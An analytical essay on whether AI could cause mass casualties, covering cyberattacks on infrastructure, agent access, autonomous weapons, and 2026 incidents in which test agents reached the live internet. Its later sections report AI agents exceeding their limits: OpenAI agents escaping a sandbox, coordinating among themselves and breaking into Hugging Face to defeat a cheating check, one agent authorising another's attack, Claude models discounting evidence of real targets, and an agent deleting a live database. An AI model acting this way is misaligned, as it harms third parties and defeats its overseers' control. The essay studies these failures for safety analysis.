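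Confirmed deaths from cyberattacks are very rare. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computer systems of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. The true number is probably higher, because it is hard to tell whether a delay killed someone who was already ill. Still, nobody has documented a cyberattack that killed 50 people.

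Long power cuts can kill many more. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without electricity, some of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold. A cyberattack with the same result would pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Killing five million people would take about 20,000 such disasters.

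An attacker who wanted to kill millions through the grid would have to cut off far more people than the hackers in Ukraine did, and for far longer. Those hackers cut power to 225,000 customers for six hours at most, which is no more than 1.35 million customer-hours. A 30-day blackout in a country with 30 million customers would total 21.6 billion customer-hours, 16,000 times as much.

A month-long national blackout could kill far more people per hour than a short one. Most people can get through an evening without electricity, but after several weeks, hospital generators may run out of fuel, water pumps may stop, and shops may have no food to sell. Each failure also makes the others harder to repair. The small death tolls from short blackouts are therefore weak evidence of how many people a month-long one might kill.

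A safeguard failure at a single site can also kill thousands of people. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least several thousand, with no hacking involved. This is one reason to take Rogers's example of the altered PLC more seriously than the boil-water notices. But even Bhopal's death toll was far below several million, and an attacker would have to defeat mechanical safeguards as well as electronic ones.

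An AI could cause millions of deaths more directly by taking control of nuclear weapons, as in RAND's scenario. None of the attacks described here is known to have come close to reaching a nuclear command system.

### Whether the record will hold

No cyberattack has yet caused mass death, although poorly protected equipment has been online for decades. Power grids also have spare capacity. Machine reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) that saboteurs in Germany attacked a substation near Cologne in September 2026 and knocked out 4,200 megawatts of generation. The wider supply stayed stable and the wider public hardly noticed, even though the physical effect was bigger than any that has been shown from an AI-assisted cyberattack.

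How reassuring this record is depends on the reason for it. If the reason is physical safeguards, more hackers with better tools should mostly cause more outages and boil-water notices. But attackers may also have held back. The head of the NCSC attributes 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A state that blacked out another country for a month could expect retaliation, possibly military. A small group that wants mass death has less to lose, but until now such groups have usually lacked the skill to carry out an attack like this.

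That lack of skill protects industrial systems less than it used to. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers once had to buy a PLC or study its manuals before they could do much with it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in CBI News that industrial systems were partly safe because so few people understood them, but an agent can now learn how they work for an attacker. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known weaknesses at scale in old technology across critical infrastructure.

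Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown how AI could change an attack like NotPetya. They built a self-spreading program around an open-weight model from 2025. In a test network, it found known flaws and configuration mistakes by itself and adapted as it moved from one computer to the next, whereas NotPetya could use only the methods built into it. The test involved an ordinary company network, however, so it doesn't show that the program could figure out how a water plant operates.

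Defenders have the same models, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. Technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and in early November British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence isn't mature enough to rely on.

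Better software does least to protect industrial machinery, because many devices can't receive updates and their owners can't easily replace them. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety then asked in ABC News's *'A concern to all'* (2026) how a rural hospital or an energy grid would manage if a well-secured technology firm couldn't keep them out. Part of the answer is that hospitals and grids can fall back on manual work, which a technology firm can't do with its servers. A hospital can go back to paper records and a grid operator can send someone to a substation, provided staff still know how to do this and the equipment still runs.

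Quick recovery depends on the equipment surviving. In Ukraine the switches still worked, and Maersk could reinstall its software on the same computers. Rogers warns that hackers are increasingly trying to disable widely used industrial controllers permanently, and that the United States doesn't have enough spares to replace many of them. Large power transformers can take more than a year to replace. An attack that destroyed such equipment at many sites at once could make an outage last months instead of hours. AI agents are most useful to attackers in this kind of attack, where the same job has to be done at every site simultaneously.

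## Access that is granted on purpose

People can decline to connect a model to the world (premise 4 of the argument), and some have. But since 2023 AI companies have repeatedly added new kinds of access and advertised each one as an improvement. Most refusals have ended within months or applied to a single supplier while its rivals carried on.

### From web pages to payment cards

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only answer its user. These products then moved chatbots up the ladder of access:

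| Date | Product and new access | Who could use it at first | What a person still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins: web pages, running code, services such as Expedia | People on a waiting list, then paying subscribers from May | Choose which plugins to switch on |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use: a screen, mouse and keyboard | Developers, as a public test | Set up the computer and decide on any further checks |
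| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator: a web browser | Americans paying $200 a month | Enter passwords and card details, and approve orders |
| February 2025 | Claude Code: a command line | A limited trial, then everyone from May | Approve commands, unless the user turned this off |
| September 2025 | Instant Checkout: shopping inside ChatGPT | American users, starting with Etsy sellers | Confirm each purchase |
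| January 2026 | OpenClaw, a free agent that became popular that month: email, calendars, messaging apps | Anyone able to install it | Whatever the owner decided |

In computer use, the model receives a screenshot and writes an instruction, such as a click at a certain point. Software carries out the instruction and sends back a new screenshot. The model needs no special connection to a program, so it can try to operate almost anything that a person operates with a mouse.

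At its release, Anthropic's system completed 14.9% of the tasks in a standard test on which people complete about 72%. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a system to perform reliably on lower-stakes tasks before anyone trusts it with higher-stakes ones, but Anthropic gave developers general access to a system that failed most of the test. The release still partly fits their view, because Anthropic called the feature experimental and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks, although developers decided which tasks were low-risk.

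In February 2026 OpenAI reported that more than a million developers had used its coding agent, Codex, in the previous month. Anthropic reported the same month that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many of them had probably switched from checking every step to intervening only when something looked wrong. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took, or 8,000 in every million, were irreversible, though an irreversible action can be as minor as sending an email.

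Companies were slower to let agents spend money. In early 2025 Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face noted, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, that technology firms had held back agents that could buy things on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. Within the year users could buy things through ChatGPT, although they still had to confirm each order. No company sets such limits for OpenClaw, so an owner who gives it a password decides alone how much to supervise it.

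At a February 2026 panel transcribed in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that a person usually acts on what a chatbot proposes, while agents work for hours or days with internet access and their users' credentials. He thought agents would have to become much more reliable before this was safe, but people had already been giving them passwords for months.

### Robots and laboratories

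Language models can give instructions to robots, though Noah Smith argued in 2023 that they can't. In July of that year, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a model that takes in a camera image and a sentence and writes a short string of numbers. Each number stands for part of a movement, such as how far to shift the arm or close the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, roughly twice as often as its predecessor. A person gave it each task, but the largest version chose between one and three movements a second, too fast for a person to approve each one.

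RT-2 mostly moved household objects. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, consider what far better robots could do. In their worst case, an attacker or a rogue AI uses robots, drones and driverless vehicles to carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads against emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area. The scenario requires an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and control of many capable machines. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that many problems remain before general-purpose robot models are practical, so the scenario doesn't describe what RT-2's successors can do, though it is a reason to think about robot design now.

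Laboratories have gone further, because much of their equipment already runs on code. In December 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4. They asked it to carry out two well-known kinds of chemical reaction with the materials available. It looked up the reactions online, chose the ingredients, calculated the amounts and wrote the program for a robot that measures out liquids. When its code for a heating device failed, it read the manual and fixed the code. People carried the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

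In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for making proteins without living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The cost of making the test protein fell by 40%. People prepared and loaded the materials. Software checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each design, but this kind of check does not catch dangerous experiments.

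Automated laboratories weaken the reassurance that text can't supply practical laboratory skill, because the machines do the physical work. But premise 4 still holds fairly well here. These laboratories are expensive, and their owners know who the customers are and decide which materials to stock. A would-be poisoner with a chatbot would have to get past all of these barriers, but a state or a well-funded group could build its own laboratory.

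### Advice and weapons

Armed forces use language models mainly to inform people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that by February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was using Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. A human reads that output and decides what to do.

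A weapon that selects and strikes targets by itself doesn't need a person to read its output and act on it. It usually runs on software that recognises images or radar signals, not on a language model. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch towards a target that an operator has picked, because jamming can cut the radio link. Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). American policy allows such weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

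On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In the memo, officials Owen West and Max Strasiser write that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

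West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building affordable "unmanned capabilities" quickly and at scale. The plan means a later government will have more machines that it could put under software control. It doesn't necessarily mean that software will choose the targets, because an unmanned aircraft may still have a remote pilot who decides when to fire.

One supplier has refused to help with fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contracts allowed national security work but prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the sequence, drawing on a court opinion:

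1. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept similar terms.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

In explaining the refusal, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help make them more reliable, but the department did not accept. Anthropic also kept negotiating. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports the company's complaint that the Pentagon's last wording made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

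Open Magazine's *The Claude War* puts the lost contract at $200 million and reports that one federal judge called the punishment retaliation. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

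The dispute was about what a contract permits, and it is not evidence that Claude was selecting targets. It does show that a company can decline, and that declining can harm the company. The refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a supplier. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said that humans would remain responsible for the use of force.

Governments could jointly refuse to grant this access, but so far they have agreed only to keep talking. On 21 November 2026, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can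 block an agreement, including those with the most to give up.

### Tools and agents

By 2012, some people hoped that very capable AI would never need to act at all. That year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation for neglecting this possibility. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the software has no goal that would give it a reason to trick the driver.

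Karnofsky divided the work of such software into two steps. First, the program uses the data it has to calculate which action would best achieve some aim. Then a "tool" displays the result for a person to consider, while an "agent" carries out the action. A programmer who can separate the steps can build either one. Karnofsky expected this to hold for very advanced AI too, and thought that a tool could be extraordinarily useful while being far safer than an agent. If it needed more data, it could suggest what to collect and leave the decision to a person.

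The technical part of Karnofsky's proposal has held up well. A language model's tool call provides such a separation, because the surrounding software can show the request to a person instead of running it. The proposal has been less accurate as a prediction of what people would choose.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, explains why people grant this access in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Users want agents for the same reason that people who ask for directions would rather have a car that drives them there. Waiting for a person also takes time, and the delay matters more as the software improves. For example, a person might spend six minutes of an hour-long job checking the result.

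| Speed of the software | Software's time | Person's time | Person's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 6 minutes | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 0.54 minutes | 6 minutes | 92% |

Removing the person would save a tenth of the time in the first row and make the whole job twelve times faster in the last. A company whose rivals have already removed the person will find it hard to keep the human check.

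Branwen adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. When strong players first teamed up with chess programs, their judgement helped, but by around 2007 the teams were increasingly losing through human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square. A bad chess move can only lose a game, though. When the stakes are higher, a person who usually adds nothing may still catch the one mistake that matters, as American officials did before they boarded the Chinese ship.

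Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can test its ideas, see what happens and choose what to learn from next. A robot arm that only studied random movements might never see a successful grip, while one that can try things improves with each attempt. And since an agent can always choose not to act, it should in principle be able to do anything a tool can. That last step assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and people worry about agents because they may not have learned this. Language models also don't fit the argument well, because they got most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text. Branwen lists one dissenter on the economics, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win in the market anyway.

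On the evidence since 2023, the economic argument is the stronger of the two. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each presented an agent that could operate a browser or a computer. They must have been working on these at the same time, so the dates don't prove that one company pushed the others into it. But a company that had decided to sell only tools would soon have been the exception. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page critical of the AI companies, also attributes the push towards agents to business sense and users' wishes.

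Governments face similar pressure. Vermeer and colleagues found few if any comprehensive ways to restrict combinations of robot abilities without risking a country's competitiveness.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore safety research, so the answer was to use security measures to stop them. This is reasonable, but it makes the original idea much less reassuring, because safety then depends on stopping people from building agents as well as on being able to build tools.

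A tool also has access to the world in the wide sense of "access". Branwen points out that Google Maps changes traffic across whole cities because huge numbers of drivers follow its suggestions.

### When people have said no

In July 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing, weeks after giving it to all paying subscribers, because it sometimes displayed articles that publishers charge for. OpenAI could withdraw access quickly because it ran the service, which would have been harder with software that people had downloaded. But it also had strong commercial reasons to fix the problem and restore browsing, which it did that September.

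Regulators have made a refusal last longer. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless taxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of them dragged an injured pedestrian about six metres. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. California had removed an unsafe supplier, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict, but people continued to let software drive, and Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded to more cities.

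Premise 4 is strongest for nuclear launch. Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, France and China, have publicly committed to keeping launch decisions under human control, and no state is known to have given them to a language model. Each of these governments controls its own warheads and would probably be among the first victims of a mistaken launch. An office manager has less reason to keep an agent out of the company's email, because the manager has much less to fear from a mistake and can save a lot of time.

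Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI systems. They rank AI systems in five levels of autonomy. At the first level, a program displays what the model wrote. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer laid out. At the third, it chooses the inputs for a tool, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and control passes from the human to the system. They considered values such as privacy, security and safety, and concluded that the risks grow as people hand over control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks, and recommend agents that leave people some control.

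They also set out the opposing view, that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. They reply that people can pursue such benefits without giving up all control. As a warning, they recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found there was no attack.

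The false alarm is a powerful argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. It is a weaker argument for supervising an agent that fixes software, where a mistake may waste an afternoon and supervision may take more time than the mistake would. Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is also based on reasoned judgement about how risks grow rather than a count of accidents at each level, so it can't measure how much danger the last step adds.

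The paper's limit on autonomy has proved hard to maintain in practice. Claude Code, which appeared within weeks of the paper, writes and runs new code, as the systems at the paper's top level do. The objection is to code that goes beyond predefined constraints, so a coding agent confined to a sandbox would still be permitted. Whether an agent is fully autonomous in this sense depends on whether its constraints hold, as well as on what its developer meant to allow.

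## Access that is granted by mistake

Confining an AI agent to a sandbox protects other people only if the sandbox has the limits its owner thinks it has. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each learned that a test environment they relied on lacked those limits, but only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

Premise 4 of the argument, that humans can decline to supply access, assumes that someone chooses whether to supply it, but a person who connects a model by accident never makes that choice.

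### How access slips through

An agent may have more permissions than its task needs, often because nobody changed a default setting. Security researchers found such a default in Google Cloud's service for running agents, according to OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). An attacker who hijacked an agent there could use its permissions to reach customers' sensitive data and Google's private code. Google updated its documentation and published advice. Customers who kept the default had formally granted this access, but few of them probably knew how far it went.

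An AI agent with excessive permissions can do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a programming agent from Replit when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. It could do so because Replit did not yet separate live data from the data its agent worked on. Lemkin recovered the records. Denying an agent access to a system protects that system much better than telling the agent to leave it alone.

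An AI system that is allowed to use a website is usually also allowed to fill in its forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, or worked around a restriction to get data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone in the area. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, though a detective who followed up such a tip would have wasted time.

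People also leave passwords where anyone can find them. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's models had got into real companies' systems three times. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the details. In one case the model guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it found credentials in a public repository. Google said that the model stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Whoever published those credentials had in effect given access to everyone on the internet, but until recently a person would have had to find them, and people will read only so many public files.

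A test environment can be online while everyone responsible for it believes it is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The prompts described the environment to Claude as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests' environments.

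Even when every setting is right, an agent may treat an instruction as permission to do more than the person meant. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist had a legitimate login and request. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, adds that the agent booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and could not undo the removal.

These mistakes often occur together, and they don't have to involve hacking. In March 2026 an agent inside Meta posted advice on an internal forum without approval. An employee followed the advice and widened some permissions, which exposed company and user data to engineers who had no right to see it. The agent didn't need permission to change the settings itself, because the employee could change them. Particle.news' *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident* reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and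 that Meta found no mishandling of user data.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest known case began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they needed. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran with reduced safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability.

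OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with one another. But the agents needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service for that, and many of them shared one password for it. They got past the remaining barriers, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

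| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team observes some of it |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
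| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified system of AI agents |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

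OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into another company. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July was about activity on OpenAI's own network, which the agents were also attacking. If they had not attacked that network, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own report did not give the figure of 700, but the company confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked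 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were mostly copies of one unreleased research model, with some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells. The figure therefore reflects how many tests were running at once more than how many different systems went wrong.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem, and that they broke in mainly to learn how to stop the automated scorer from rejecting those answers as cheating. The break-in was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

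The difficulty of the test also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had given its agents a lot of computing time and, in effect, no acceptable way to give up.

Some agents did stop. One called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another noted that the task did not cover attacks on real companies, and paused. Then a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

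By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and collected passwords for other internal systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they had also used accounts on four other online services after somebody left the account passwords exposed. On 19 July the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

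The agents did much less damage than this access would have allowed. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses, and the company's published software was clean. This was lucky, since an intruder who altered a popular model could have reached all its users. The agents did change one private repository and propose a change to the code, but nobody released the proposed change. Nobody was hurt, and no machinery was involved.

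People had deliberately provided the installation service and the shared password, which gave the agents part of this access. Hugging Face's users had left passwords in public. The agents got the rest by exploiting unknown flaws, which nobody could have deliberately closed off. But less of the access can be put down to ignorance as the weeks go on. OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and in June other staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says that the version it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

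### The cases that came to light afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Three models behaved differently with the same kind of open connection:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had orders to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. It attacked the real one, recognised that it was real, assumed that it must be part of the exercise, and carried on.
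- Claude Mythos 5 published a piece of malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. Before that, it had tried and failed to obtain money for a phone number that it needed to open an account.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

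In July Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, reasoning that the models had believed what their prompts told them. In September it withdrew that judgement. A closer study found that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that it was on the real internet, and had pursued its task recklessly.

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and changed the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's good behaviour was also fragile, since it kept attacking in most reruns. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared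 with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

The search for transcripts to share with METR uncovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

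Irregular's mistake affected Meta too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model was supposed to attack a fictitious company in a test environment but instead broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the company's internal systems. Irregular says it has resolved the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing.

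Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem with an internet connection it had opened on purpose. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges in late July, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that the agents' actions against real people and organisations failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm. Some of the prompts contained errors, according to Scientific American, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task properly.

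In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Noah Smith expected a rogue model's early failures to make organisations more careful. The events of 2026 partly support this. After OpenAI disclosed its failures, Anthropic looked for similar ones within days and found them. But most of the failures had by then gone unnoticed for weeks or months, and Google did not disclose its cases until a newspaper asked about them.

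### How often to expect a mistake

A small chance of error becomes a near certainty when enough people run enough agents. Suppose that each deployment of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of gaining a connection that nobody intended. With 5,000 independent deployments, the chance of at least one such connection in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5,000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3%. The expected number is five. Both inputs are invented, but 5,000 is a modest number of deployments given how many developers already use coding agents.

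Mistakes are independent if a mistake in one deployment doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. But real deployments share contractors, cloud providers, default settings and software. All four of Anthropic's incidents and Meta's case involved tests by the same contractor, so they shouldn't be counted as five independent events.

When deployments share a set-up, unintended connections happen less often but involve more agents at once. Suppose the 5,000 deployments consist of 10 groups of 500, each group shares one set-up, and each set-up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. The chance of any unintended connection in a year is now only about 1%, but when it happens, 500 agents get online together. The average is still five connections a year, but they all fall in rare, much worse years. In the Hugging Face case, a single shared service connected hundreds of agents, and they could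 pool what they learned.

The 99.3% is the chance of a connection, not of a disaster. Most agents that get online unexpectedly have no reason to attack anybody. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various faults in the company's own sandboxes, none of which led to a compromise outside them. To cause mass harm, an agent would also need to be trying something dangerous, have the skill to do it, reach something that can kill people, and go unstopped for long enough.

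If one unintended connection in 10,000 led to serious harm, five connections a year would mean one such event every 2,000 years. With 5 million deployments instead of 5,000, it would be one every two years. Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is close to the true rate, which will probably change as models get better at using whatever they find. But the calculation still rules out any safety plan that depends on nobody ever making a mistake.

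### The dispute over what went wrong

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, largely agrees in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She writes that AI developers had long expected something like this and still don't know how to prevent it, and that the policies of the time would not have required either company to tell anyone.

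Others thought OpenAI was boasting about its own negligence. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that OpenAI described a failure of control as proof of its models' power while it was preparing to sell shares. She quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She thinks the models escaped because "someone left the door open", and that lawmakers who accept OpenAI's version will pass the wrong laws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the announcement was primarily publicity and secondarily an admission of fault (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

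OpenAI's technical report, published four weeks after Klonick wrote, supports her case in some respects. It revealed the June alert, after which the test continued, and the quick restart in July. But an open door is a poor description of how the agents got out, since they had to find and exploit unknown flaws. That description fits Anthropic's and Meta's cases much better. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes those two companies' incidents to configuration errors and OpenAI's to an agent that exploited an unknown vulnerability.

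OpenAI's commercial motive is a good reason to distrust its tone, but the main facts have other sources. Hugging Face described an attack carried out "end to end" by autonomous agents five days before OpenAI said whose agents they were. As the victim, Hugging Face had no reason to advertise an unknown attacker. METR and Redwood then read the transcripts, although OpenAI asked them to examine only one week of events.

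*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes a calmer view of the Hugging Face incident, treating it as the sort of accident that complicated technology produces. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems are so complex that even flawless management can't prevent every accident. The essay compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the internet. The worm did little lasting harm and led to the first team for coordinating the response to computer emergencies. On this view, a minor accident is worth having because people learn from it before a serious one happens.

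The history is encouraging, but the learning took a long time. According to the essay, the network of response teams took more than a decade to build, and there may be less time now. Perrow's lesson was less comfortable than the essay's, since he wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning systems that were bound to fail. OpenAI's management was far from flawless, so we can't tell from the incident whether flawless management would have been enough.

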